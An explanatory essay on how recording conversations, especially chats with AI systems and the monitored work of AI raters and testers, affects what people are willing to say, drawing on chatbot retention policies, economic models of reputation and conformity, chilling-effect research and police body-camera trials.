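# How recording AI-mediated interactions affects what people are willing to say

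## What candour is, what gets recorded, and who supervises AI

Conversations with AI systems usually leave a record. The company behind a chatbot stores what the user types and what the model answers, AI note-takers turn meetings into searchable transcripts, and in some clinics an AI scribe listens to the visit and drafts the doctor's note. The observer effect is any change in behaviour that comes from knowing or believing that one is observed, and researchers have studied it for decades with cameras and human observers. AI adds many more records, and it can read through records that people wouldn't have time to review. This matters for privacy and for how AI gets built, because companies train and check their models with the opinions of people who often work on monitored screens.

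AI companies pay raters to read two answers from a model and choose the better one. A rater might think one answer is bad because it flatters the user and gets a date wrong. But she knows from her team lead's comments that the company likes this warm style, and a program on her laptop takes screenshots while she decides. If she chooses that answer anyway, the company receives a data point that looks the same as an honest one.

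This rater is hypothetical, but real raters work under these conditions. In July 2025 xAI told the "tutors" who train its chatbot, Grok, to install the work-tracking program Hubstaff. It captures screenshots and tracks web addresses, applications, keystrokes and mouse movements during working hours, according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Puts His AI Company's Employees Under Surveillance*. The human resources department wrote that the software would give "clearer insights into daily tutoring activities", while one employee called it "surveillance disguised as productivity". xAI gave tutors without a company laptop until 11 July to install it on their own computers, but changed its terms after journalists contacted the company, according to ITC.ua's *Elon Musk forced Grok developers to install software to track work activity*.

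Candour means saying what one believes or prefers, including what is unwelcome or reflects badly on oneself. It differs from accuracy, since a candid person can be wrong. People are careful when a record makes them try harder to be accurate, prepared and civil. They are guarded when it makes them withhold, soften or falsify what they believe. Someone who keeps quiet out of tact, and would have done so without a record, is not guarded in this sense.

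Being careful and being guarded are not opposites, and the same person can be both within a minute. A doctor who knows that an AI scribe is listening may state every dose aloud and check the patient's allergies twice, but keep to herself that she is unsure of the diagnosis. An engineer in a transcribed meeting may read the test results beforehand and quote them correctly, but not say that he would postpone the launch. Anyone who checked only whether the recorded statements were true would miss these omissions and conclude that recording had improved both of them.

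### Five facts inside the word "recorded"

The phrase "this call is recorded" runs together five facts that can come apart.

1. A record exists. Often this is ambient recording, which runs by default in the background and which nobody started for a particular purpose.
2. The speaker knows. A hidden recording can do harm later, but it cannot change what the person says at the time. Someone who wrongly believes that a microphone is on may hold back although nothing is running.
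3. Someone reviews it. Review means that a person or an AI system actually examines the record. Most recordings once went unheard, because listening to an hour of talk takes an hour. A language model can read thousands of transcripts overnight.
4. Someone can tell who spoke. This is attribution, and it can survive the removal of a name if the words themselves give the speaker away.
5. Someone can use it against the speaker. A use limit is a rule on who may see a record and for what purpose, such as a ban on using it for discipline.

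The rater knows that a record exists and that it can be traced to her. She does not know whether anyone looks at the screenshots, or whether marking down a favoured answer would count against her. A person chatting with Google's Gemini at home may never have thought about the log, and Google disconnects chats from the account before outside reviewers see them. Recording can change what people say only through what they believe about the record and its use. A company can therefore change people's behaviour without changing its storage, for instance by announcing a review, or by promising to limit how it uses the records, if people trust the promise.

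### What companies keep

The most detailed recent comparison of chatbot records is *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026). Theodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, reviewed the policies, help pages and settings screens of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek as they stood between 1 and 23 February 2026. He did not audit the companies' systems, so his findings concern what they reserve the right to do. He concluded that every major provider trains on consumer chats by default, and that all five allow people to read some of them. The evidence on training is weaker for DeepSeek, whose policy permits it but does not clearly explain the default or how to opt out. *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (Stanford HAI, 2025) summarises an earlier comparison of six American developers, based on 28 documents, which found that all six train on chats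 by default and that some keep chats indefinitely.

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented the change for Claude as a choice for users. Christakis counts it as training by default because the switch was already on, so a user who accepted the new terms without turning it off agreed to the training.

The current storage periods for personal accounts come from three companies' own pages: OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

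| Service | Ordinary chats | Chats that people review or software flags |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | No separate period clearly stated when Christakis looked |
| Gemini | 18 months unless the user picks another period; 72 hours with activity saving off | Up to 3 years after review, even if the user deletes the original |
| Claude | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training | Up to 2 years for flagged chats, up to 7 for the safety scores attached to them |

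The anoni.net community rechecked Google's help pages on 8 November 2026 and found the training, 72-hour and three-year rules still in place (*Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats*, 2026).

Deletion is therefore less final than it looks to users. Courts can also suspend it. In a lawsuit brought by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, an obligation that ended on 26 September 2025.

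OpenAI says authorised staff or contractors may open a chat to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support, handle legal matters, or improve models unless the user has opted out. The company logs each such access. Google sends a subset of chats to reviewers and asks users not to enter confidential information that they "wouldn't want a reviewer to see". Christakis points out that users typically cannot find out whether a reviewer has read a particular conversation. Two users with identical logs can therefore make different guesses about whether theirs were read.

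Whether a recorded conversation can be traced to its writer is just as unsettled. Google and Anthropic both cut the link to the user's account before review, but a long description of an illness or a family quarrel can still identify its writer. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* that since June 2026 Anthropic has also required some Claude users to submit scans of government ID and a selfie. Those users' accounts are linked to a verified identity.

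Christakis did not cover business accounts, where the rules have changed most since he wrote. Some organisations had agreements under which Anthropic stored nothing. From 9 June 2026, the company required 30 days of storage for its most capable models even from these organisations, arguing that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, its staff may open a conversation only after a flag for potential serious harm or at the customer's written request, and a tamper-proof log records every access. Less than three months later, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced that the data would instead be kept in cloud storage controlled by the customer. This option was available by 23 November, according to Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for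 Mythos and Fable model use* (2026).

This gives the customer more privacy, but it may give the customer's employees less, because their employer, which sets their pay and can dismiss them, now holds the log. Whether a manager can open it depends on the customer's own rules.

AI meeting note-takers and clinical scribes have no common storage period. A note-taker joins a call, transcribes it and writes a summary, which usually goes to the participants or into the organisation's files. A scribe turns the audio of a visit into a draft note, which the clinician corrects and signs. The note then enters the medical record, while the audio and transcript may be kept for a much shorter time. The details depend on contracts, employers' settings and professional secrecy, which is why Christakis set workplace and healthcare systems aside.

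These tools also record people who never opened an account. The voice modes of ordinary chatbots do too, as Christakis notes, because a microphone picks up other people in the room. Google asks users to get permission before recording anyone in a live voice chat. It also acknowledges that Gemini can switch on by accident, and that a recording may begin a few seconds before activation.

### Who supervises AI, and what companies ask of them

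An AI supervisor is a person whose judgements steer or check an AI system. Some supervisors give preferences, saying which output is better, and others give reports of what went wrong. Much of the later evidence depends on this distinction. Another person can often check a report, for example by looking in a log to see whether the agent deleted a file, but nobody can check a preference that way. When supervisors are guarded, the two also fail differently. A tester who keeps quiet about a fault leaves a gap in the data, while a rater who must choose between two answers and picks the one her employer likes adds a false preference.

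Raters and annotators mostly supply preferences. The people who review Gemini chats supply something between preferences and the reports that testers write. They judge whether answers were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and they write better ones. In its advertisement for one testing job, 8VC's *MACROHARD Tutor*, xAI asks for people who can spot subtle bugs and unexpected behaviour in agents that operate a computer, and lists comfort with audio, video and screen recording as a required qualification. Operators watch a running system and step in when it makes a mistake. Humans in the Loop, a company whose working conditions Fairwork (2025) assessed, sells this kind of live monitoring alongside data annotation.

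Professionals who sign off AI work are supervisors too, even without the title. When a doctor corrects an AI scribe's draft, her corrections serve as a report on the scribe. A full report would also include any error she noticed only after signing, which is hard to admit in writing. Safety employees at AI companies face a similar difficulty on a larger scale, because their job is to report faults in the product that funds their salaries.

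Ordinary users also help supervise AI when they press thumbs up or thumbs down. When they do, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years (*Is my data used for model training?*, 2026). Christakis found that at OpenAI and xAI, a click can make the conversation available for training even if the user had opted out. Users therefore can't use these buttons to complain about a bad answer to an embarrassing question without also sharing the question.

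Human preferences shape a model's behaviour mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes two answers, A and B, to the same prompt, and a person picks one. After many such choices, the company trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r* such that the probability of a person choosing A over B equals 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). It then trains the original model to write answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for changing too much from its starting point. Suppose that three of ten raters prefer A, seven prefer B, and all choose candidly. The fitted difference r(A) − r(B) is ln(3/7), or about −0.85, and training pushes the model towards B. If four of the seven instead choose A because they think the employer wants it, the difference becomes +0.85 and training pushes the model towards A. The data don't show which choices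 were insincere. In AI Now Institute's *America Already Has an AI Underclass*, an article from the GPT-4 period, the researcher Sasha Luccioni credited targeted human feedback with much of the progress since GPT-2. People also disagree about whether even candid ratings capture what people value.

### The measurement problem

Even a complete transcript does not show what people withheld. It contains the doses a doctor mentioned but not the doubt she kept to herself. Researchers therefore rely on proxies, each of which can change for more than one reason. Word counts fall when people hold back, but also when they get to the point. A drop in complaints against police officers who wear cameras could mean that the officers behave better or that fewer people dare to complain. When someone raises a sensitive topic with a chatbot, researchers can see that the person disclosed something, but not which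 details they left out. Self-reports depend on people being candid about their own lack of candour, and are subject to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good.

Two of these proxies diverged widely in a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, found that 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average respondents doubted that their chats would stay private. Yet 47% said they discussed health with ChatGPT, and 35% personal finances. Their concern may be real but have no effect on what they type. Or they might have typed more without the log, and there is some evidence that chatbot users censor themselves. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations because it had no group whose chats were not recorded.

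The same respondents each judged 30 short scenarios that varied who received the chats, why, and under what safeguards. Asking for consent, anonymising the chats and removing identifying details made sharing more acceptable. The recipient and the purpose had no detectable effect. This suggests that people care whether their chats can be traced to them, though the scenarios measured what they find acceptable rather than what they would say.

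Comparing people who know they are being recorded with people who do not comes closer to answering the question. If researchers assign people to these groups at random, a difference in what the groups disclose shows withholding on average, although it cannot identify who withheld. But researchers have to record both groups to compare them. Studies therefore vary what people believe about the record, whether it carries their name, or who will read it, and only rarely whether one exists.

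## Why a record could make people careful, guarded or neither

Economists and legal scholars were developing theories about how people behave when observed long before chatbots kept logs. Some of these theories predict that people will work harder, and others that they will say whatever their audience seems to want. Under certain conditions, the same models predict no change. Nearly all of them assume that people care what someone else will later think of them. They differ mainly in their assumptions about what the observer can see and what people know about their own ability.

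### Effort and later pay

The discipline effect is the extra effort and preparation people put in when others can see their work. The standard explanation comes from the economist Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999). It describes a manager who works hard, even though her employer cannot write effort into a contract, because her results will affect her later pay.

The model runs in periods. At the start nobody, including the manager, knows how able she is. In each period she chooses how hard to work, and her output is the sum of her ability, her effort and luck. Employers see only the total. They subtract the effort they expect from her, treat the remainder as a noisy sign of ability, and pay her in advance what they expect her to produce next. Working harder therefore doesn't raise her current wage, but it raises employers' estimate of her ability and, with it, her later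 wages. Employers aren't misled, because they allow for the effort. But if she worked less than they expected, she would look less able than she is, so she keeps working.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, a study of the committee that sets American interest rates, give the condition for her best choice of effort:

g′(a*ₜ) = Σ βˢ × h_ε / (hₜ + s × h_ε), summed over s = 1, 2, 3 and so on

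- a*ₜ is the effort she chooses in period t, and g′ is the cost of a little more effort at that level. The cost function g is convex, so each extra hour costs her at least as much as the one before.
- β is the discount factor, a number below 1 that converts next period's wage into today's value.
- s counts the periods ahead.
- hₜ is the precision of what employers already know about her ability. It grows with every period they observe.
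- h_ε is the precision of a single period's output as a sign of ability. More luck in the results means a lower h_ε.

The fraction is the weight employers will give today's output when they estimate her ability s periods from now. Holmström's original formula started the sum one period too early, as though today's effort could still raise a wage already paid. Heinsalu (2018) corrected this in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* and found that the results stay qualitatively the same.

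A record that shows someone's work more clearly raises h_ε, which increases every term in the sum and therefore effort. Every term shrinks as hₜ grows, so people early in their careers work hardest. They usually also respond most to better observation. For example, if a record doubles h_ε from 1 to 2, the weight of today's output in the next estimate rises from 0.20 to 0.33 for a newcomer with hₜ = 4, but only from 0.05 to 0.09 for a veteran with hₜ = 20.

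Newcomers gain the most from better observation only if a single observation is noisy compared with what people already know about them, although Hansen and colleagues treat this pattern as a clear consequence of the formula. For a complete unknown with hₜ = 0.1, the weight is already 0.91 and better observation raises it only to 0.95, because one imprecise observation is enough to determine almost everything employers would think.

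A searchable archive has two opposing effects in this model. It shows this month's work more clearly, which raises h_ε and strengthens a person's reason to prove herself, but it also shows everything she did before, which raises hₜ and weakens that reason. Prat (2005) notes in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* that Holmström had already noticed the second effect. The model also assumes that the people who see the record can affect her future. A rater on a two-week contract who expects no reference has little reason to work harder because of a log, however detailed it is.

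### Agreement as a way to look able

A record also shows which side a person took. The conformity effect is the loss of dissent and independent judgement when others can see who said what. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) explained why managers who worry about their reputations might copy each other's investments and ignore their own information.

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, two managers decide one after the other whether to invest. Smart managers receive useful information and dumb managers receive noise, but neither manager knows which kind she is. The labour market later judges both by what they chose and how the investment turned out. The model assumes that smart managers tend to make the same mistakes, so if the second manager contradicts the first, the market suspects that at least one of them received noise. If they agree and turn out to be wrong,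 they may both still be smart but unlucky. The second manager therefore protects her reputation by following the first.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that herding does not require shared mistakes, except in a special case. An example with invented numbers that fit their version of the model shows why. Suppose an investment has a 60% chance of paying off, and each manager's private information is right 65% of the time. The first manager gets good news and invests. The second gets bad news, which exactly cancels the good news she infers from the first manager's choice, so she again puts the chance of success at 60%. The market will think better of her if her choice matches the outcome, so she invests too, and nobody learns of her bad news. If success earns 1 and failure loses 2, her expected return is −0.2, so her investors would have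 wanted her to decline.

In both versions the market sees what each manager chose. Prat asked what happens when it sees only whether the choice worked out. In his example, with software testers in place of his unnamed experts, half of all systems have a serious fault and half of all testers are skilled. A skilled tester always recognises a faulty system but can only guess when the system is sound. An unskilled tester guesses every time. No tester knows whether she is skilled.

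If the manager learns only whether each verdict was right, testers do best by reporting what they found, and they are right five times in eight. If the manager also sees the verdicts, a tester who calls a faulty system sound reveals that she is unskilled, because a skilled tester never makes that error. Wrongly calling a sound system faulty doesn't reveal her skill, since skilled and unskilled testers do this equally often. A tester who found no fault therefore protects herself by saying "faulty" anyway. Once all testers do this, they are right only half the time, and the manager can no longer tell who is skilled.

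These testers are guarded, but they say what they think a skilled tester would say rather than flattering anyone. In a company where people associate skill with quick approval, the same motive would lead testers to keep quiet about faults.

The result also depends on how much a skilled tester's accuracy differs between sound and faulty systems. If skilled testers recognised sound systems at least three times in four, they could still give honest verdicts while being observed, and the manager would learn more about each tester without distorting the verdicts. Prat's model thus predicts that observation makes people conform in some workplaces and doesn't change their behaviour in others, depending on what skill consists of.

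In Prat's model, people stay honest because they fear being proved wrong. The better an employer can observe consequences, the more it can observe actions without encouraging conformity. An employer can't check a rater's preference the way it can check a tester's report, so a log of ratings contains only actions. If Prat is right, raters should conform more than testers under the same surveillance.

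Prat also expects institutions to keep decisions private until their results are known, and points to Sweden, where citizens have no right to information about a public decision until officials have implemented it. He quotes the US Supreme Court, which wrote in its 1974 Watergate ruling that people who expect publicity "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances". His evidence from markets is more tentative. American pension funds earned less than mutual funds even though professional investors watched them more closely and heard their managers explain their strategies. This fits Prat's model, but the two kinds of fund also differ in other ways.

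### Exaggerated dissent

The herding models assume that people do not know their own ability. If they do know it, they can distort their views in the opposite direction. Hansen and colleagues summarise several models in which someone who knows that her information is poor takes an unexpected position to look clever. Later work by Ottaviani and Sørensen combines both predictions. Experts with no idea of their own ability lean towards the expected answer, while experts who know it well may overstate their private view to seem confident. Making opinions visible strengthens whichever tendency is already present.

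A transcript full of objections is weak evidence that people spoke candidly. A tester whose job is to find problems might object to a release she privately considers safe, because recorded objections make her look rigorous.

Researchers can test these ideas by comparing newcomers with experienced people, since newcomers have more reputation to gain or lose. Hansen and colleagues cite a study of stock analysts by Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in which inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus forecast than experienced ones, as a conformity model predicts. If the inexperienced analysts had been exaggerating their dissent, they would have strayed further from the consensus. Hansen and colleagues similarly compared newer and older members of the interest-rate committee, but that comparison belongs with the before-and-after studies.

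### Preference falsification

Herding concerns what people believe about the facts, while the economist Timur Kuran's *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) concerns what they want. Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for expressing a preference that differs from one's private one because of social pressure. In his account, a speaker weighs the outcome her statement might bring about, how others will treat her for it, and the satisfaction of speaking her mind. In a large group, one person's statement hardly affects the outcome, so she mainly chooses between other people's approval and her own self-respect. The rater chooses approval when she picks the flattering answer to please her team lead.

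Falsification also spreads, because people can judge what others think only from what they say in public. Suppose that five engineers all privately want to postpone a launch. The first will object unprompted, the second will object once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on, until all five have objected. Then suppose that the company starts to transcribe its meetings, and this makes the first engineer wait until one colleague has objected. Nobody objects, and the transcript shows no opposition to the launch. The engineers' private opinions are the same in both meetings, and the record has made only one of them less willing to speak.

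### Fear of punishment or pressure to conform

Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people hold back lawful speech or action because they fear the consequences of being observed. Lawyers disagree about which consequences matter.

The legal theorist Frederick Schauer gave the leading account in 1978. He argued that people avoid saying things that are legal because courts make mistakes, rules are vague, and defending oneself is expensive. He regarded this as a "branch of decision theory", in which a speaker weighs the risk of punishment and keeps quiet if it is too high.

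In *Understanding Chilling Effects*, Penney (2022) objects that this account is narrow and empirically weak. He argues that people who are unsure how to act look to what others do, and that being watched pushes them to follow what they take to be the norm. He therefore treats legal and privacy harms as secondary. Part of his evidence is a 1930s experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, who put people in a dark room and asked how far a point of light had moved. The light was still, but an optical illusion made it seem to move. People gave widely varying answers when alone. In groups of three, answering aloud, they converged on a shared answer, and they stuck to it when Sherif tested them alone again.

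Sherif's subjects had no punishment to fear, so the experiment shows that people can conform without that threat. But they were judging how far a light appeared to move, and they had no stake in the answer and no firm opinion about it, unlike a safety engineer who is sure that a product is dangerous.

If people hold back because they fear punishment, a believable promise not to punish them should restore most of their candour. If they hold back to fit in, the promise would do less, and hiding who said what from colleagues might help more. The two explanations also predict different distortions. Fear mostly makes people say less, while conformity can also lead them to say things they think others expect. Kaminski and Witnov add in *The Conforming Effect* that people under surveillance may conform without being aware of it, in which case asking them whether the record changed what they said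 would miss part of the effect.

Levy (2022), in *Chilling Effects and Unequal Subjects*, found Penney's argument persuasive. Penney has since expanded it into a book that names four causes of chilling: observation, uncertainty, personalisation, and power or authority. According to Chen's *Book review* (2026), Penney concludes that threats aimed at a particular person chill the most. If so, a manager who quotes an employee's own chat back to her should have a far stronger effect than a line in a privacy policy saying that staff may read chats.

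Evidence for the older account comes from Hong Kong, where a national security law with vague bans on "seditious" and "secessionist" speech came into force on 30 June 2020. Wang and Mayer (2022), in *Self-Censorship Under Law*, compared Twitter users in Hong Kong with a random sample of other users. The Hong Kong users were more than twice as likely to delete old posts, and over a third more likely to delete or restrict their accounts. They also wrote less and less about topics that mainland China censors. Punishment was a real prospect, since police arrested at least 100 people under the law in its first six months, with at least 24 of the arrests involving charges over speech.

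People have the most reason to delete an old post if they fear the police will find it. But users of a popular local forum were also urging one another to delete their posts, so some people may have deleted theirs partly or entirely because others did. Chatbot users rarely face anything like arrest, so the Hong Kong results are weak evidence of how strongly an ordinary chat log would affect them.

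### Illustration: the cost of candour

The fear-of-punishment account can be put in one line. A person speaks openly if

b > q × p × c

where b is the benefit to her of speaking, q is the chance, as she sees it, that someone reviews the record, p is the chance that a reviewer reads the remark as damaging, and c is what it then costs her.

As a hypothetical example, let b = 1, p = 0.2 and c = 50. Her average loss from a reviewed remark is then 0.2 × 50 = 10, so she stops speaking once q passes 0.1. If a human reviewer listens to one recording in a hundred, q is 0.01 and her expected loss is 0.1, a tenth of the benefit, so she speaks. If her employer then has a language model read every transcript, q rises to nearly 1 and her expected loss to nearly 10. She stops speaking, although her employer records nothing more than before. Trials of automated footage review in police departments are valuable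 because they add review for officers who already wore cameras.

The formula also shows why a study might find no effect. A fivefold increase in review, from 1% to 5% of recordings, still leaves q below 0.1, so she says what she said before. If q was already 0.2 when the study began, she was already silent and had nothing left to withhold.

An employer that wants to keep reviewing everything can still lower c. If a limit on how transcripts are used reduces c from 50 to 4, then p × c is 0.8, and she speaks even when review is certain, provided she trusts the limit. Removing names from the transcripts may also lower c. Automated review, however, could raise p, for example if the software classifies a joke as a serious remark.

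Review can also benefit the speaker. A tester who reports a fault usually wants someone to read the report and fix the problem, so for her b depends on q. If having her report read is worth more than 10, she gains by speaking whenever there is any chance of review, and a higher chance gives her more reason to speak. A complaint about her own manager might be worth making only if someone other than the manager reads it.

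Penney would say that people do not calculate like this. Adding a fixed amount of discomfort for going against the group in front of others partly allows for his objection. If that discomfort is greater than b, she stays silent even when nobody will ever open the recording, so limiting its use will not change her mind.

### Averages that hide opposite responses

People differ in what they could lose by speaking and in what they gain from a record or a rule. In *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (Penney, 2017), women and younger people were more likely to hold back. But laws against cyberbullying seemed to make women more willing to share content online, perhaps because they expected less abuse. People who had not been threatened themselves also held back when someone in their social network had received a legal notice.

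A record can make some people more open and others less without changing the average. Suppose that 100 testers each report eight faults a month, and their company starts recording their screens. Twenty of them are afraid of looking slow or negative and cut their reports to four a month. The other eighty work more thoroughly and report nine. The first group files 80 fewer reports and the second files 80 more, so the total is still 800 and the average is still eight.

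If a study published only the average, readers would conclude that recording had no effect, when it changed every tester's behaviour. The new reports may also be less useful than the missing ones. If the extra eighty reports describe minor display errors that a careful tester notices on a second look, while the lost eighty would have described faults nobody wanted to hear about, the company knows less about its product than before.

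Random assignment does not solve this problem, because it guarantees only a fair comparison of averages. Researchers can check whether differences between people have grown, or follow the same people from before recording began. They can also decide in advance which groups to compare, such as newcomers and veterans, based on career-concerns models, or people who could lose their jobs over a remark and people who could not, based on the cost-of-candour formula.

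## Body-camera trials and how police officers behave

The largest body of experiments on recording people at work concerns police officers. A body-worn camera is a small video and audio recorder worn on an officer's uniform, pointing outwards. American police departments bought many of these cameras during the 2010s, after protests over police killings of Black people. Researchers could often assign them at random to officers or shifts. Such trials are rare outside policing, according to *Body-worn cameras to prevent workplace aggression among ticket inspectors*, which describes plans for one.

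Supporters of body cameras expected that officers who knew they were being recorded would be less likely to hit or insult people, and that people who noticed the camera would be less likely to provoke officers.

### Rialto and the trials that followed

The criminologist Barak Ariel and his colleagues ran what was probably the first randomised trial of police body cameras, in Rialto, California, in 2012. For a year, they randomly assigned 54 officers' 988 shifts to be worked with or without cameras. Officers used force 17 times on shifts without cameras and 8 times on shifts with them, according to a summary reposted by Crime in America.

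That is only 25 incidents. If cameras made no difference and the two kinds of shift were equally common, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 11% of the time. CrimeSolutions' *Body-worn Cameras*, a set of ratings from the US Justice Department, nevertheless counts the fall in force as statistically significant, which conventionally means that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than 5% of the time. Williams, Weil and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Body-Worn Cameras in Policing* that the data are too noisy for even a 52% fall to meet that standard. CrimeSolutions reports no significant difference in complaints from the public between the two kinds of shift.

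Ariel then led trials in other police forces, again assigning cameras by shift. Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020), in *Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, list ten of these sites, all anonymous, with between 22 and 870 officers each and about 2,100 in total. For eight departments in Britain and the United States, CrimeSolutions reports no significant effect on police use of force and a significant rise in assaults on officers. Ariel's team suggested that officers who are too conscious of the camera may hesitate to take control of a situation. Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016), in *Contagious Accountability*, found almost no difference in complaints between shifts with and without cameras (a standardised difference of 0.053). They argued that officers carried their better habits over to shifts without cameras. Complaints would also be similar across shifts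 if cameras had no effect, so testing this explanation requires a comparison with officers who have no contact with cameras.

*A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019) covered 2,224 officers in Washington DC, about forty times as many as in Rialto, and assigned cameras to officers rather than shifts. It found very small and statistically insignificant effects on use of force, complaints and other police activity. The estimate for force was a 9% rise, but the data were compatible with anything from a 12% fall to a 30% rise.

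An Australian trial had worse results. In *The Results of a Randomized Controlled Trial of Police Body-Worn Video in Australia*, Clare, Henstock and colleagues (2019) studied Western Australia Police Force officers for six months in 2016, assigning cameras at random across shifts. CrimeSolutions gives the programme its lowest rating, "Negative Effects", for both force and complaints, meaning that cameras did not reduce them and may have done harm. It also rates the cameras as effective at increasing field interviews, in which officers stop and question people. Officers who question more people have more chances to use force or cause a complaint, which might explain part of the result. Officers may also have reported more of what they did because the camera had captured it anyway.

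### Thirty studies together

Lum and her colleagues combined the research for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policy. They found 30 studies completed by September 2019, 20 of them randomised, and calculated 116 effects on 12 outcomes. For studies with data from before and after the cameras arrived, they compared the change among officers with cameras to the change among officers without them. For example, if use-of-force incidents fell from 100 to 80 in the camera group and from 100 to 90 in the other group, the ratio would be 0.80 / 0.90, or about 0.89. The estimated effect of the cameras would then be an 11% fall, rather than the full 20%.

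The table gives the averages from Lum and colleagues. The last column is the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true averages that fit the data.

| Outcome | Studies | Average change with cameras | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police use of force | 26 | −6.8% | −19.5% to +7.9% |
| Complaints against officers | 22 | −16.6% | −30.0% to −0.7% |
| Assaults on officers, injuries and resistance | 15 | +15.9% | −4.9% to +41.3% |
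| Arrests | 13 | −3.9% | −12.7% to +5.8% |
| Activity that officers start themselves | 8 | +3.8% | −5.2% to +13.5% |
| Calls from the public that police attend | 6 | +2.6% | −3.0% to +8.6% |
| Traffic stops or tickets | 5 | −5.0% | −33.1% to +34.8% |
| Field interviews or stop-and-frisk | 4 | −12.0% | −37.5% to +24.0% |
| Incident reports written | 3 | −8.0% | −21.7% to +8.0% |
| Response time | 3 | −0.2% | −1.7% to +1.3% |
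| Citations other than for traffic | 2 | +6.4% | +5.8% to +7.1% |
| Time spent at the scene | 1 | −4.6% | −12.0% to +3.4% |

Only the results for complaints and non-traffic citations are statistically significant, and the citations result comes from only two studies. The complaints result is fairly consistent from place to place. Results for use of force vary between studies more than chance would explain, so the average change of −6.8% may describe hardly any actual department. When Lum and colleagues left out Ariel's ten anonymous sites, because little was known about how police there had used the cameras, the estimated fall in use of force grew to 12.8% and the estimated rise in assaults on officers grew to 34.2%, though neither was quite significant.

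Officers usually report their own use of force, which makes changes in reported force hard to interpret. An officer wearing a camera may report a shove she would otherwise have left out, since the footage could contradict her. Lum and colleagues judged this bias likely in every study of force. It could hide a real improvement. If cameras made officers both gentler and more honest, the official count might not change.

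Williams and colleagues updated the averages by adding two large studies. In the first, Braga and colleagues assigned cameras by precinct to 3,889 New York officers. Complaints fell by 21.1%, while force rose by a statistically insignificant 1.9%. In the second, Kim used data from 2,380 American departments to compare those that had adopted cameras at different times, and found 41% fewer killings by police (interval 2% to 76%). With both studies included, Williams and colleagues estimated that cameras reduce complaints by 16.9% (interval 3.8% to 28.2%) and force by 9.6% (interval from a 21.3% reduction to a 3.8% increase). These two estimates are often quoted without their intervals.

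The figure for force is not statistically significant. It also combines different measures, because Kim's results cover killings and injuries, while the earlier studies mostly counted every reported use of force. Neither average includes the Australian trial. It came out in December 2019, after Lum and colleagues had finished their search, and Williams and colleagues did not add it.

Williams and colleagues still consider cameras worth buying, because even a modest fall in police use of force would be worth far more than the equipment costs. This is a reasonable way to decide under uncertainty, but they overstate the evidence when they write as if their p-value of 0.152 meant a one-in-seven chance that cameras have no effect. The p-value means that if cameras had no effect, an estimate at least this far from zero would turn up about one time in seven.

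### Why the results differ

In most of the 30 studies, department policy required officers to record most of their official duties, but some departments allowed wide exceptions. Lum and colleagues sorted the studies by how much choice officers had about when to record. Use of force fell by an average of 15.8% in the twelve studies where officers had little or no choice, and rose by an average of 22.1% in the eight where they had a lot. Neither average clearly differs from zero, but the trend toward more force with more choice is statistically significant (p = 0.025).

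How officers used their cameras seems to matter even more than the rules they were given. Force fell by 29.2% (interval −46.4% to −6.5%) in five studies where officers mostly followed the researchers' instructions, but rose by 20.1% in ten studies where they often did not. Ariel's protocol was meant to remove officers' discretion over recording, but commanders at some of his sites restored it.

This is suggestive, but nobody assigned strict rules to departments at random. A department that can get its officers to switch on their cameras can probably also get them to follow its rules on force. Lum and colleagues also ran more than thirty comparisons of this kind, so one or two would probably reach significance by chance. Rules do at least seem to affect whether officers record. *Departmental policies key to police officers' decisions to activate body-worn cameras* (2022) describes a Phoenix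 study which found that departmental policy may be the most important factor in whether officers activate their cameras.

Another possible explanation for weak results is that colleagues' cameras also recorded officers who weren't wearing one. In Washington, officers from both groups went to the same scene in nearly a third of the calls in the trial. Assigning cameras by shift avoids this, but each officer then works both with and without a camera, and may behave the same way on both kinds of shift. Lum and colleagues thought that mixing of either kind was likely in 24 of the 30 studies. It usually makes the groups look more alike, which hides part of any effect.

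In Boston, researchers gave cameras to some officers in certain districts and kept other districts free of cameras. Williams and colleagues report that in the camera districts, complaints against officers without cameras fell by 38.3% compared with officers in the other districts. Comparing only officers within the same district would not have revealed this fall.

Mixing is more likely to have hidden an effect on complaints than on use of force. If it had hidden a large effect on force, the four studies with less mixing should show one, but force fell by an average of 7.3% in those studies and 6.8% in the rest. In New York, where cameras were assigned by precinct, complaints fell but use of force barely changed.

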